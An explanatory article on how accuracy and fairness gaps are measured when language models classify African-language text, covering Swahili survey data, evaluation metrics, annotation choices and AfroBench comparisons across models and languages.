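# Accuracy and fairness gaps between languages and ethnic groups when language models classify African-language text

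## Languages, ethnic groups and what a text classifier does

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as a topic, a sentiment, or "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Language models now do much of this work, usually less accurately in African languages than in English. Within a single language, they can also apply a label more often to one ethnic group's writing than to another's. Researchers have compared accuracy across dozens of African languages. There is much less evidence about ethnic groups who write in the same African language, and most of it comes from one set of survey answers that Kenyans wrote in Swahili.

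Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) collected those answers from 2,170 people for *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*. One question asked what made them most anxious about visiting a doctor's office. One respondent wrote about the money for treatment and about not knowing which illness the doctor's report would name. Another wrote about not knowing what health problem one has, or what the treatment and medicine will cost after the tests. Both described roughly the same two fears, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the first respondent's anxiety score was 0.95 and the second's was 0.31.

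The researchers calculated the scores from each respondent's answers to a series of rating-scale questions about anxiety, not from the sentences. They then labelled everyone above the median (the middle score) "high" and everyone below it "low". A score of 0.95 is almost certainly "high" and 0.31 is probably "low". A classifier that reads only the text has to guess which side of the median each person's score fell on, and a human reader might well fail too with these two answers.

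### Two ways of classifying

Two common ways to build such a classifier both start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text.

A fine-tuned encoder is the smaller and older option. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content. The encoder XLM-RoBERTa was trained on text in 100 languages, and AfriBERTa on text in 11, most of them African. To turn an encoder into an anxiety classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and feeds the model answers with known labels. After each batch, the training program compares the model's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Oketch and colleagues went through their training answers five times. They also split the data into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, so they never tested a model on answers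 it had been trained on. They repeated this with each part as the test set.

What comes out of the encoder is a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles the "high" examples. The label comes from a threshold. Suppose the encoder gives the two answers above 0.62 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5 both get a "yes", meaning "high anxiety". If the developer raises the threshold to 0.6, the second answer becomes a "no", though neither the text nor the model has changed. (This score is the classifier's own, and has nothing to do with the 0.95 and 0.31 from the questionnaire.)

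Prompting a model requires no extra training. The developer gives a large language model instructions and the text, then asks for a label. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a few. Oketch and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 three labelled answers each, told them to reply "Yes" or "No", and used a simple program to find the word in the reply. A reply of only "Yes" includes no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the developer can ask the model for a number, as the same researchers did in a separate version of the task, or use the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes".

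Neither fine-tuning an encoder nor prompting a large language model works best for every task. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English benchmarks, at much lower cost. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that many of the strongest established baselines for African languages still use an encoder, alone or paired with a text generator. But fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and low-resource languages have few labelled datasets and little digital text. *Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on topic classification in Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro, four languages of southern Nigeria, with 701 training sentences. Prompting improved steadily as examples were added, up to 20, and it overtook a fine-tuned AfroXLMR, an encoder adapted to African languages.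 All the prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone choosing a method in late 2026 would do well to test both.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose that a classifier has labelled 100 answers, of which 40 are really "high" (the correct label is "yes") and 60 are "low". A confusion table sorts them by correct label and by the classifier's label:

| | Classifier: "yes" | Classifier: "no" |
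|---|---|---|
| Correct label "yes" | 30 | 10 |
| Correct label "no" | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labeled correctly, here 30 "yes" texts plus 40 "no" texts out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of the classifier's "yes" labels that were correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of the real "yes" texts that the classifier found, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of the real "no" texts that the classifier labeled "yes", here 20 of 60, or 33%.

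F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the "yes" class this gives 0.67. The same calculation for the "no" class, with precision of 80% and recall of 67%, gives 0.73. Macro F1 is the average of the class scores, here 0.70. It counts each class equally, however few texts the class has, so a classifier can't score well by always choosing the most common class. One that labelled all 100 texts "no" would reach 60% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.38.

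The F1 of a single class is less effective at exposing a classifier that gives every text the same label. On data split evenly between "yes" and "no", a classifier that labels everything "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 for the "yes" class. This matters when a paper reports one F1 without saying which kind. The best F1 on the Kenyan anxiety answers was also 0.67.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is calculated from scores, without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" text. If two "yes" texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two "no" texts score 0.6 and 0.2, the "yes" text has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the classifier outputs only "yes" or "no", the AUC equals the average of the recalls for the two classes, which is 0.71 in the table above.

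AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fail to show important practical differences. If a classifier scored every text from one community 0.2 too low, the AUC within that community would stay the same, but fewer of the community's texts would pass a threshold of 0.5 and get a "yes".

### Three comparisons

All these measures describe a single set of texts. To find a gap, someone has to split the texts into at least two groups, and how they split them matters a lot.

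A language gap is a difference in a classifier's accuracy between texts in different languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for English and 14 African languages. On topic classification, GPT-4.1 scored 89.7 in English and averaged 84.8 in the African languages. Gemma 3, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored 87.3 in English and averaged 74.2 in the African languages.

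Researchers can also keep to one language and sort texts by who wrote them, for instance Swahili answers from Kikuyu respondents and Swahili answers from Luo respondents. A difference between these author groups in the classifier's labels or errors is a group gap. Such a gap can arise even when the texts don't mention any group. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) call this "implicit bias" in *The Authors Matter* and illustrate it with two friendly English messages that mean the same thing. A classifier labelled the one with "Yes, I going" positive and the one with "Yup, I goin" negative. The second message uses wording more common among African Americans.

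Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately, by training a classifier on tweets in which white authors had written four fifths of the positive examples and Black authors four fifths of the negative ones. On new tweets, the classifier missed 63% of the positive ones by Black authors and 21% of those by white authors. Because the researchers chose the skew and the tweets were in English, the experiment shows how a group gap can arise but not how large it would be in Swahili or Hausa. For Swahili, Oketch and colleagues found gaps between Kenyan author groups on some tasks and with some models.

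The last way to sort texts is by the group they are about, called the target group. Liu and colleagues use "explicit bias" for unfair results on texts that name a group. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, describes a Kenyan case in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. In early 2025, a Facebook user's comment dismissed a political post as meant for "tugeges", a word Meta listed at the time as a slur against Kikuyu people. Meta's automated system removed the comment. The Board overturned the removal, finding that many Kenyans use the word to mock blind political loyalty, whatever the voter's ethnicity. The system looked for listed words, so the commenter's ethnic group did not affect the removal.

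These comparisons are easy to confuse because the same text can be part of all of them. For example, a Kamba woman may write a Swahili comment about Luo politicians. If a dataset records only the group that each comment mentions, researchers can use it to test whether the classifier overreacts to the word "Luo", but not whether Kamba writers get worse results than others. A good average score for Swahili doesn't rule out either problem.

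### Why language and ethnic group do not coincide

An ethnic group is a community that people identify with by descent, culture and often language. In much of Africa, however, language is a poor stand-in for ethnicity. Azime and colleagues count over 2,000 African languages, and many people use several. Oketch and colleagues note that Swahili alone links more than 40 communities in Kenya.

The number of people who speak a language can differ greatly from the number who identify with an ethnic group of the same name. In 2024 the survey network Afrobarometer (2025) interviewed 2,400 Kenyans, and only nine gave "Swahili" as their ethnic community. But 811 named Swahili as the language they spoke at home, and interviewers conducted 1,374 of the interviews in it.

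| Respondents out of 2,400 | Own ethnic group | Spoken at home | Language of interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9 | 811 | 1,374 |
| English | 1 | 63 | 855 |
| Kikuyu | 411 | 266 | 52 |
| Luhya | 369 | 149 | 0 |
| Luo | 257 | 171 | 74 |
| Kamba | 238 | 176 | 24 |
| Somali | 120 | 108 | 9 |

These are raw counts from the data file, not estimates of shares of the Kenyan population. The last column also depends on which questionnaires the interviewers carried. Logan (2017), in *800 languages and counting*, explains that Afrobarometer prefers to translate into no more than six languages per country, so the zero for Luhya does not necessarily mean that nobody wanted to speak it. Still, the mismatch between ethnicity and language is clear, and it also appears in older data. Logan reports that 1% of Kenyans named Swahili as the language of their group of origin, while 92% said they spoke it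 well. The size of the mismatch varies by group. The Somali counts for ethnicity and home language nearly match, while fewer than half as many respondents spoke Luhya at home as identified as Luhya.

Knowing that a text is in Swahili tells a tester little about the writer's ethnic group, so testers can't see an accuracy gap between groups until someone asks the writers which group they belong to. The average accuracy for the whole language can almost completely hide such a gap. If a classifier is right on 80% of texts from nine tenths of the writers and on 60% of texts from the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 78%, close to the 80% for the majority.

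Both kinds of gap can also affect the same people. If members of a community mostly write in their own low-resource language, poor accuracy in that language affects them as a group, even if the classifier treats everyone who writes in Swahili alike.

### What unequal labels can do

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how people use it. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) distinguishes allocational harms, in which groups get unequal shares of resources or opportunities, from representational harms, in which a system misrepresents a group or fails to acknowledge it.

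Errors in patient triage can cause allocational harm, and classifiers already help with triage in Kenya. The nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. According to Penn State, the service receives 1.1 million messages a month, often in a mix of English and Swahili. In June 2022 Jacaranda deployed TRIM-AI, a system that helps its staff find the urgent messages. As a hypothetical example of an ethnic gap, if such a system missed urgent messages from one community more often than from others, women in that community would wait longer for help.

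The use of text classifiers in content moderation is documented, and so is an error. The user who wrote "tugeges" got an account strike and waited five months for Meta to restore the comment. Word meanings also differ between countries. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya. Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants* takes this example from *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Platforms may also remove more harmless Swahili posts by one Kenyan ethnic group than by another, but this remains hypothetical.

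The documented work on opinion surveys is research. Oketch and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Obiria, Ngigi and Machuke on classifying Swahili text for opinion analysis in Kenyan universities. The harm is again hypothetical. Suppose 60% of the answers from each of two communities support a policy, and a classifier misses 10% of the supportive answers from one community and 30% from the other, with no other errors. The published figures would be 54% and 42%, an apparent 12-point ethnic divide on a question where the two communities agree.

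## Choosing the groups, the texts and the labels

To measure a gap between languages or ethnic groups, researchers must choose which groups to compare, which texts to classify and which labels to treat as correct. A poor choice can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

### Assigning writers to groups

The most direct way to learn someone's ethnic group is to ask. Oketch and colleagues asked their Kenyan respondents for their "tribe" and let them decline to answer. Asking makes sense if an ethnic group is understood as a community that people identify with. But dropping people who decline can skew the results, because they may differ from people who answer, for instance by being warier of how others will use the information. And if the question allows only one answer, someone with a Luo father and a Kamba mother can't give both groups.

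Sorting Afrobarometer's Kenyan respondents by home language would put a third of them into a "Swahili" group that hardly any of them identify with. Home language could still be the better choice for a tester who suspects that the language people grow up with affects their Swahili.

Region is often a weak substitute for language or ethnic group. For *AfriSenti*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) searched Twitter by location to collect posts in African languages. Lagos is in the Yorùbá-speaking southwest of Nigeria, but a search there returned tweets in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and English. A tester who counted every Lagos writer as Yorùbá would mislabel many of them.

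Guessing writers' communities from their names requires no contact with them, so it is convenient for social media data. But many users don't post under their real names, some names are common in several communities, and some women take a husband's surname. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of one community's texts "yes" and 40% of another's, and the communities are the same size. If the guess is wrong for one person in five in each community, one-fifth of each guessed group belongs to the other community. The measured rates are then 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

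### What merging groups hides

Small groups give unreliable numbers, so researchers often merge them. Oketch and colleagues merged groups in two ways. In one analysis they treated Kikuyu and Kamba respondents as the "privileged" class and everyone else as the "protected" class. In another they compared Bantu with non-Bantu groups. Bantu is a large language family that includes Kikuyu, Kamba, Luhya and Swahili. Luo and Somali are outside it, since Luo is a Nilotic language and Somali is a Cushitic one.

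The researchers made the second split because Bantu languages build words in similar ways and share sound patterns, so a Kikuyu speaker might write Swahili differently from a Luo speaker. But the split is based on the origin of each ethnic group's language, whatever the respondent speaks, so a Luo respondent who grew up speaking Swahili still counts as non-Bantu.

The split also puts Luo and Somali respondents together, although their languages belong to different families. Suppose a classifier labels 50% of Kikuyu and Kamba texts "yes", along with 40% of Luo texts and 60% of Somali texts. If there are equal numbers of Luo and Somali texts, the non-Bantu average is 50%. The comparison then shows no gap between Bantu and non-Bantu groups, even though the Luo and Somali rates differ by 20 points.

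The first analysis classes Luhya respondents, who made up 15.3% of the sample, as "protected", while the second classes them as "privileged" because they are a Bantu group. Oketch and colleagues call Kikuyu and Kamba the "top two tribes", but by their own counts Luhya and Luo respondents both outnumbered Kamba respondents. A tester who has to merge groups should at least also publish the results for each separate group, with the number of people in it.

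### Legal limits on ethnic data

Data protection law also affects the choice of groups. Under Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019), data revealing a person's "ethnic social origin" is sensitive personal data, and sections 44 to 47 deal with the grounds for processing it. Testers who rely on consent must also follow the *Data Protection (General) Regulations*, which require them to tell people who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for and, where relevant, whether it will be used in automated decisions. The Act probably also covers ethnicity guessed from names, because the guesses are an attempt to reveal ethnic origin.

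Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Act includes "race or ethnic origin" in its definition of sensitive data. The Act also lets the country's Data Protection Commission add categories, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act prohibits processing information about race or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as consent. Testers therefore need to establish their legal basis before collecting any data. If that basis is consent, the consent form needs to cover the fairness test.

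### Translated test sets

It helps to compare languages on the same content. For FLORES-200, a dataset built for testing machine translation, professional translators translated 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage into about 200 languages. Azime and colleagues count 57 African languages among them.

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned part of this collection into a test of topic classification. Four of its authors, all native English speakers, read the 2,009 publicly available sentences in English and gave each a topic. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a sentence about the heart pumping blood, two chose "science" and two chose "health". The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts.

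The researchers then removed sentences without a clear topic and dropped the rarest topics. They also dropped "nature", which overlapped with science and geography and made their classifier less accurate. That left 1,004 sentences on seven topics. The researchers copied each English sentence's label to all its translations. The languages include Swahili, Kikuyu and Luo, according to *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024). The test set has only 204 sentences, so each one accounts for about half a percentage point of accuracy.

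Because the labels are the same everywhere, a doubtful one affects every language. A bad translation affects only one language and can look like a weakness of the classifier. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers review the two public parts of FLORES and correct the mistakes:

| Language | Sentences corrected, first part (of 997) | Sentences corrected, second part (of 1,012) |
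|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Xitsonga | not reported | 83 (8.2%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |

The reviewers suspected that much of the Hausa text came from machine translation. Few sentences matched Google Translate's output exactly, but several of the wrong words did. The Hausa version of "Planned Parenthood", the name of an American organisation, used words for "parents" and "planned". In isiZulu, the London street Whitehall was translated as "white wall". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth described Nadia as both the baby and the patient.

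Many other corrections dealt with spelling or with borrowed words that have a standard local equivalent, and these probably affect a topic classifier less than a lost name does. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured how much the text changed but didn't rerun any classifiers, so their counts don't show by how many points the errors lowered SIB-200 accuracy. Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, also uses FLORES text. If models score badly in a language on both tests, the same faulty translations may be part of the reason.

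Asante Twi, a language of Ghana, has similar problems. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked a native speaker to check the first 50 sentences, and the speaker judged 27 correct. The researchers scored the quality at 70 out of 100, against the 90 claimed for FLORES, but they wrote their own formula because they couldn't find a detailed definition of the original score. A second formula, which counts errors per word, gave 94. The 23 faulty sentences are firmer evidence than either score, though they reflect one person's judgement.

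Taguchi and colleagues also point to a problem that better translators couldn't fully solve. Annotators found many of the English sentences too specialised and too centred on the English-speaking world. The Twi annotator, for example, didn't know how to translate "season" in the sporting sense. The same content isn't equally natural in every language. English is also the original, so some of the gap between English and an African language on SIB-200 may come from the translation.

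### Texts people wrote themselves

AfriSenti contains more than 110,000 untranslated tweets in 14 African languages, including Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese. Each tweet is labelled positive, negative or neutral. The tweets keep features of everyday writing that a translator would clean up, such as code-mixing and missing tone marks. For example, the Hausa words for "dad" and "mum" differ only in tone, and people usually type both as "Baba".

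The dataset's contents depend on how the researchers found the tweets. According to Muhammad and colleagues, Amharic was the only African language that Twitter's language filter covered, so they combined searches by place with lists of words. Some lists held very common words. Others held positive and negative words, because searches for common words sometimes returned too many neutral tweets. Both the search method and the filtering varied by language. For example, the team removed offensive tweets from the Algerian Arabic data. Tweets found through words like "love" or "hate" may be easier to classify than ordinary ones.

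The mix of labels also differs a lot between languages. In the versions of these datasets used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 67% of the Amharic tweets are negative, while the most common Hausa label, neutral, covers 42%. A classifier that ignored the text and always chose the most common label would therefore be 67% accurate in Amharic and 42% in Hausa.

All this makes the scores hard to compare across languages. In Muhammad and colleagues' tests, the large version of AfroXLMR scored 80.7 on Hausa and 47.3 on Xitsonga. The model had 14,173 Hausa tweets to train on but only 805 in Xitsonga, and its pretraining had included Hausa but not Xitsonga. A Xitsonga user would get a much worse classifier, but we can't infer from the 33-point difference how the model would do on Xitsonga with equal training data and similar tweets.

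### Where the labels come from

In the Kenyan survey, the labels come from the writers' own answers to rating-scale questions, which avoids the bias that can arise when a reader interprets the text. But communities may use rating scales differently. If members of one group tend to avoid the ends of a scale, they will get middling anxiety scores even when they are very anxious. Splitting everyone at the median will then label some of these very anxious people "low".

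Most datasets rely on readers for their labels instead. For most AfriSenti languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet and the team kept the majority label. If all three chose different labels, the team discarded the tweet. Discarding these tweets makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes some of the texts that people read differently. Agreement between annotators, measured with a version of kappa, ranged from 0.66 for Hausa to 0.20 for Oromo. Muhammad and colleagues also released the individual labels, because earlier research had found that majority votes can hide disagreements that stem from annotators' backgrounds.

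In May 2026, Belay and colleagues tested whether classifiers improve when they learn from those individual labels. They used 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Their baseline model was trained on the majority labels. For the alternatives, they calculated how well each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled. A clustering program then grouped annotators with similar patterns of agreement, usually into three clusters, and each cluster voted on its own label for each text. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for example, 11 annotators formed three clusters. Only 15 datasets needed clustering. In the rest, the same few people had labelled every text, so each annotator counted as a cluster.

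The researchers tried three ways of learning from the clusters. An "ensemble" is a separate model for each cluster. A "multi-label" model predicts all the clusters' labels through one shared output layer, and a "multitask" model has a separate output layer for each cluster. In every case the predictions then vote on a final label. The average macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Task | Majority labels | Ensemble | Multi-label | Multitask |
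|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

The gain on sentiment is doubtful. For Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5. A classifier that called every tweet neutral would get the same score, because 66% of the tweets are neutral, which gives an F1 of 79.5 for that class and 0 for the other two, an average of 26.5. The majority-label scores for Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá are also within half a point of what a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label, which suggests that training failed in all four languages. (For Yorùbá, the paper gives 21.9 in one table and 51.9 in another.) The multitask model seems to have failed in the same way on Amharic. Across the other seven languages, majority labels average 52.5 and multitask 50.9, so multitask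 no longer has an advantage.

The evidence for the hate-speech result is stronger. Multitask models outperformed majority-label models on 12 of the 13 datasets, although by less than a point on two of them.

Even there, Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority label. The gain means that learning from individual annotators helped the model predict that label, not that it better predicted the labels of annotators who disagreed with the majority. The datasets identify annotators only by anonymous numbers, so nobody can check whether the clusters follow ethnic lines.

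### When communities read a text differently

If communities understand a word differently, a majority vote can turn a correct classification into an error. AfriSenti's Twi annotators encountered one such word, "tweaa", which was once an insult but has become a playful expression.

Suppose that one community uses "Tweaa" as a joke, a second still hears it as an insult, and two of the three annotators come from the second. Those two will label the first community's jokes negative. Suppose also that 10 of 100 posts from the first community contain the word, and a classifier labels all 100 as their writers meant them. Its measured accuracy for that community is 90%. A classifier that treats every "Tweaa" as an insult, and gets the other posts right, scores 100%. A developer who chooses by measured accuracy will choose the classifier that mislabels the first community's jokes.

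Annotators can also misread a text because they don't know all the languages in it. Some annotators of the Mozambican tweets came across code-mixed text in unfamiliar languages, and the Xitsonga data included two variants, Changana and Ronga.

To find such errors, a tester can recruit annotators from each community and score the classifier separately against each community's labels. If accuracy on one group's writing rises sharply when its own members supply the labels, part of the apparent gap came from the labelling. This method requires recording the annotators' ethnic groups, so the legal rules on sensitive data apply to the annotators as well as the writers.

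| Kind of dataset | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences, such as SIB-200 | How accuracy differs between languages on the same content | Gaps between author groups, or accuracy on everyday writing |
| Tweets with majority labels, such as AfriSenti | Accuracy on real usage in each language | How much of a difference in scores comes from the language itself |
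| Texts with individual labels from anonymous annotators | Which texts readers disagree about | Whether the disagreement follows ethnic lines |
| Survey answers with self-reported ethnic group, such as the Kenyan Swahili data | Gaps between author groups in one language | Gaps between languages, or how different communities would read the answers |

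## Comparing accuracy between languages

To compare languages on more than one task, researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of test datasets with fixed scoring rules. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. Most of the datasets already existed, including SIB-200 and AfriSenti. The newest model in the paper's results is GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

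### How AfroBench works

Ojo and colleagues wrote five prompts for each classification task and tested every model with all five. For models they could download, their software compared the probabilities the model gave each possible label. They calculated accuracy or F1 for each language, averaged those scores within each task, and then averaged the 15 task scores to get one number per model.

That overall number doesn't help much in choosing a classifier, because it also covers translation, summarising and maths. Also, 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets. Suppose a model would score 83% on topic classification and 66% on a harder task in either of two languages, but the second language has only a topic dataset. The first language's average will be 74.5% and the second's 83%, although the model is equally good at both. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani,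 2025) reduces this problem in its own benchmark by adding a smaller version with the same nine languages in almost every task.

AfroBench also has a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, mainly to save money. Running GPT-4o on the full benchmark cost about $2,500. The Lite version has seven tasks in English and 14 African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Shona, Swahili, Wolof, Xhosa, Yorùbá and Zulu. Three of the tasks are classification:

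- Topic: the model assigns each of the 204 SIB-200 test sentences to one of seven topics.
- Intent: the model sorts 640 requests per language into 40 kinds, such as freezing a bank account or playing music.
- Inference: the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. There are 600 pairs per language.

The inference data comes from *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), for which professional translators translated existing English pairs. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French.

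### English and the African average

Each cell below gives the accuracy in English, the average accuracy in the 14 African languages and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points. Random guessing would score about 14% on topic, 2.5% on intent and 33% on inference.

| Model | Topic | Intent | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 89.3 / 66.6 (22.7) | 84.0 / 31.4 (52.6) | 67.8 / 43.7 (24.1) |
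| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3 / 74.2 (13.1) | 79.6 / 55.2 (24.4) | 65.5 / 51.2 (14.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.7 / 81.3 (7.4) | 86.8 / 75.6 (11.2) | 88.5 / 63.6 (24.9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.8 / 84.9 (1.9) | 87.6 / 82.5 (5.1) | 87.0 / 66.5 (20.5) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.2 / 83.0 (6.2) | 86.2 / 78.4 (7.8) | 89.2 / 66.3 (22.9) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 89.7 / 84.8 (4.9) | 87.8 / 84.4 (3.4) | 88.5 / 67.5 (21.0) |

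GPT-4.1's gap on topic classification is about ten of the 204 sentences. Its gap on inference is more than four times as large, probably because a model can often recognise a topic from a few familiar words, such as a name or a borrowed term, while misunderstanding one word can make it misjudge whether two sentences contradict each other. A small gap on topic classification is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a subtler task equally well in both languages.

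English scores can also be a poor guide to choosing a model. On intent classification, Gemma 2 27B is only 2.2 points behind GPT-4o in English, so a developer who tested only in English might well pick Gemma because it is free to download. In the African languages, Gemma classifies fewer than a third of the requests correctly, while GPT-4o classifies more than three quarters correctly.

### Which gaps narrowed

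The intent gap shrank by more than half from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The topic gap shrank by 1.3 points and the inference gap by 1.9, though 0.7 points of that last change came from a lower English score. The Gemma models improved much more, but they started out worse. Gemma 3's intent accuracy in the African languages was 23.8 points higher than Gemma 2's, though still well below GPT-4o's.

Gemini's topic gap fell from 7.4 points to 1.9, but about a third of that fall came from a lower score in English. A gap can also be small because a model does poorly in every language. The smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 36.3 on intent in English and 27.8 in the African languages. Its gap of 8.5 points is close to GPT-4o's, but both scores are too low for the model to be useful for this task.

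### Newer models

The scores in the table all come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and there are few sentence-classification results for newer models. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell if evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On claims about culture and news, with the relevant evidence marked, GPT-5.2 was 97.5% accurate in English and averaged 81.9% in ten African languages.

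This gap of 15.6 points doesn't come only from the model's command of each language. Annotators wrote the claims from different Wikipedia and news articles in each language, so the claims may be harder in some languages. Swahili had the lowest score, 71.2%, although models usually do better in Swahili than in most African languages on such tests. The Swahili claims or their labels may partly explain the low score.

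AfrIFact also includes health claims that translators put into all ten African languages, which allows a fairer comparison. The researchers tested AfriqueQwen-14B, a downloadable model adapted to African languages, on these claims. Given the evidence but no worked examples, it scored 33.2% in English and 33.7% in the African languages, which is no better than guessing among three labels. After the most successful fine-tuning, it scored 65.2% in English and 60.0% in the African languages. Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate in all ten African languages but also created a gap of about five points between them and English.

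*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in nine African languages, but the task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. With five worked examples, GPT-4o was 78.6% accurate, GPT-5.2 83.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7%. The best fine-tuned encoder, a version of AfroXLMR, reached 90.6%. The newer models are clearly better than GPT-4o at this task, but the dataset has no English text to compare with. The results also may not carry over to classifying sentences. Wolof was among Gemini 3.1 Pro's best languages here, but it had the lowest overall scores in AfroBench-Lite.

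### Which languages are in the average

IrokoBench's inference data covers 16 African languages, the 14 in AfroBench-Lite plus Ewe and Twi. GPT-4o averaged 66.3 on the 14 but 64.3 on all 16, because it scored only 45.0 in Ewe and 55.8 in Twi. On intent classification, it averaged 78.4 on the 14 and 74.0 on the same 16, which implies an average of only about 43 in Ewe and Twi.

The Lingala inference data is probably faulty, perhaps because some labels don't match their sentence pairs. GPT-4o scored 32.7 on it, which is what guessing would give, and four other models in the same comparison did no better, including an encoder whose pretraining had included Lingala. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of IrokoBench's multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly in Lingala, slightly above its average of 60% across African languages. Without the Lingala inference scores, GPT-4o's inference average on the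 AfroBench-Lite languages rises from 66.3 to 68.9, and its gap with English falls from 22.9 points to 20.3.

The choice of languages matters even more on topic classification. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues include results from another evaluation that used many more of SIB-200's languages, grouped by region:

| Region | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 59.9 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
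| Americas and Oceania | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Southeast Asia | 75.8 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
| South Asia | 81.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| East Asia | 85.0 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| West and Central Asia | 85.3 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 85.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Western, Northern and Southern Europe | 85.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

All three models score lowest on languages from Africa. GPT-4o averages 74.9 on these languages, compared with 83.0 on AfroBench-Lite's 14 languages. Its English score of 89.2 is 14.3 points above the first average and 6.2 points above the second. The two averages come from separate evaluations, so different prompts may explain part of the difference. The choice of languages may also contribute, because SIB-200 includes languages with little text online, such as Fon, Nuer and Dinka, and models tend to do worse in such languages.

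Even a narrow average can hide large differences between languages. Azime and colleagues note that in topic classification, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but considerably worse in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. The average also gives Wolof, with about 5 million speakers, the same weight as Hausa, with 77 million. GPT-4o's inference accuracy was 52.7 in Wolof and 75.2 in Hausa, so a developer whose users all speak Hausa would learn more from the Hausa score than from any African average.

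Two papers can also use the name AfroBench-Lite for different sets of languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) keeps the benchmark's seven tasks but adds every African language available in each dataset. It also scores translation differently, so its overall averages aren't comparable with those of Ojo and colleagues.

### Prompts, examples and training data

Ojo and colleagues report each model's best result from the five prompts, so that a poorly suited wording doesn't lower its score. GPT-4o's inference score in the African languages was 64.3 with the best prompt but averaged 58.4 across all five. On hate speech, the scores were 63.5 and 49.5. The choice of prompt mattered much less for topic classification, where the scores were 74.8 and 73.3.

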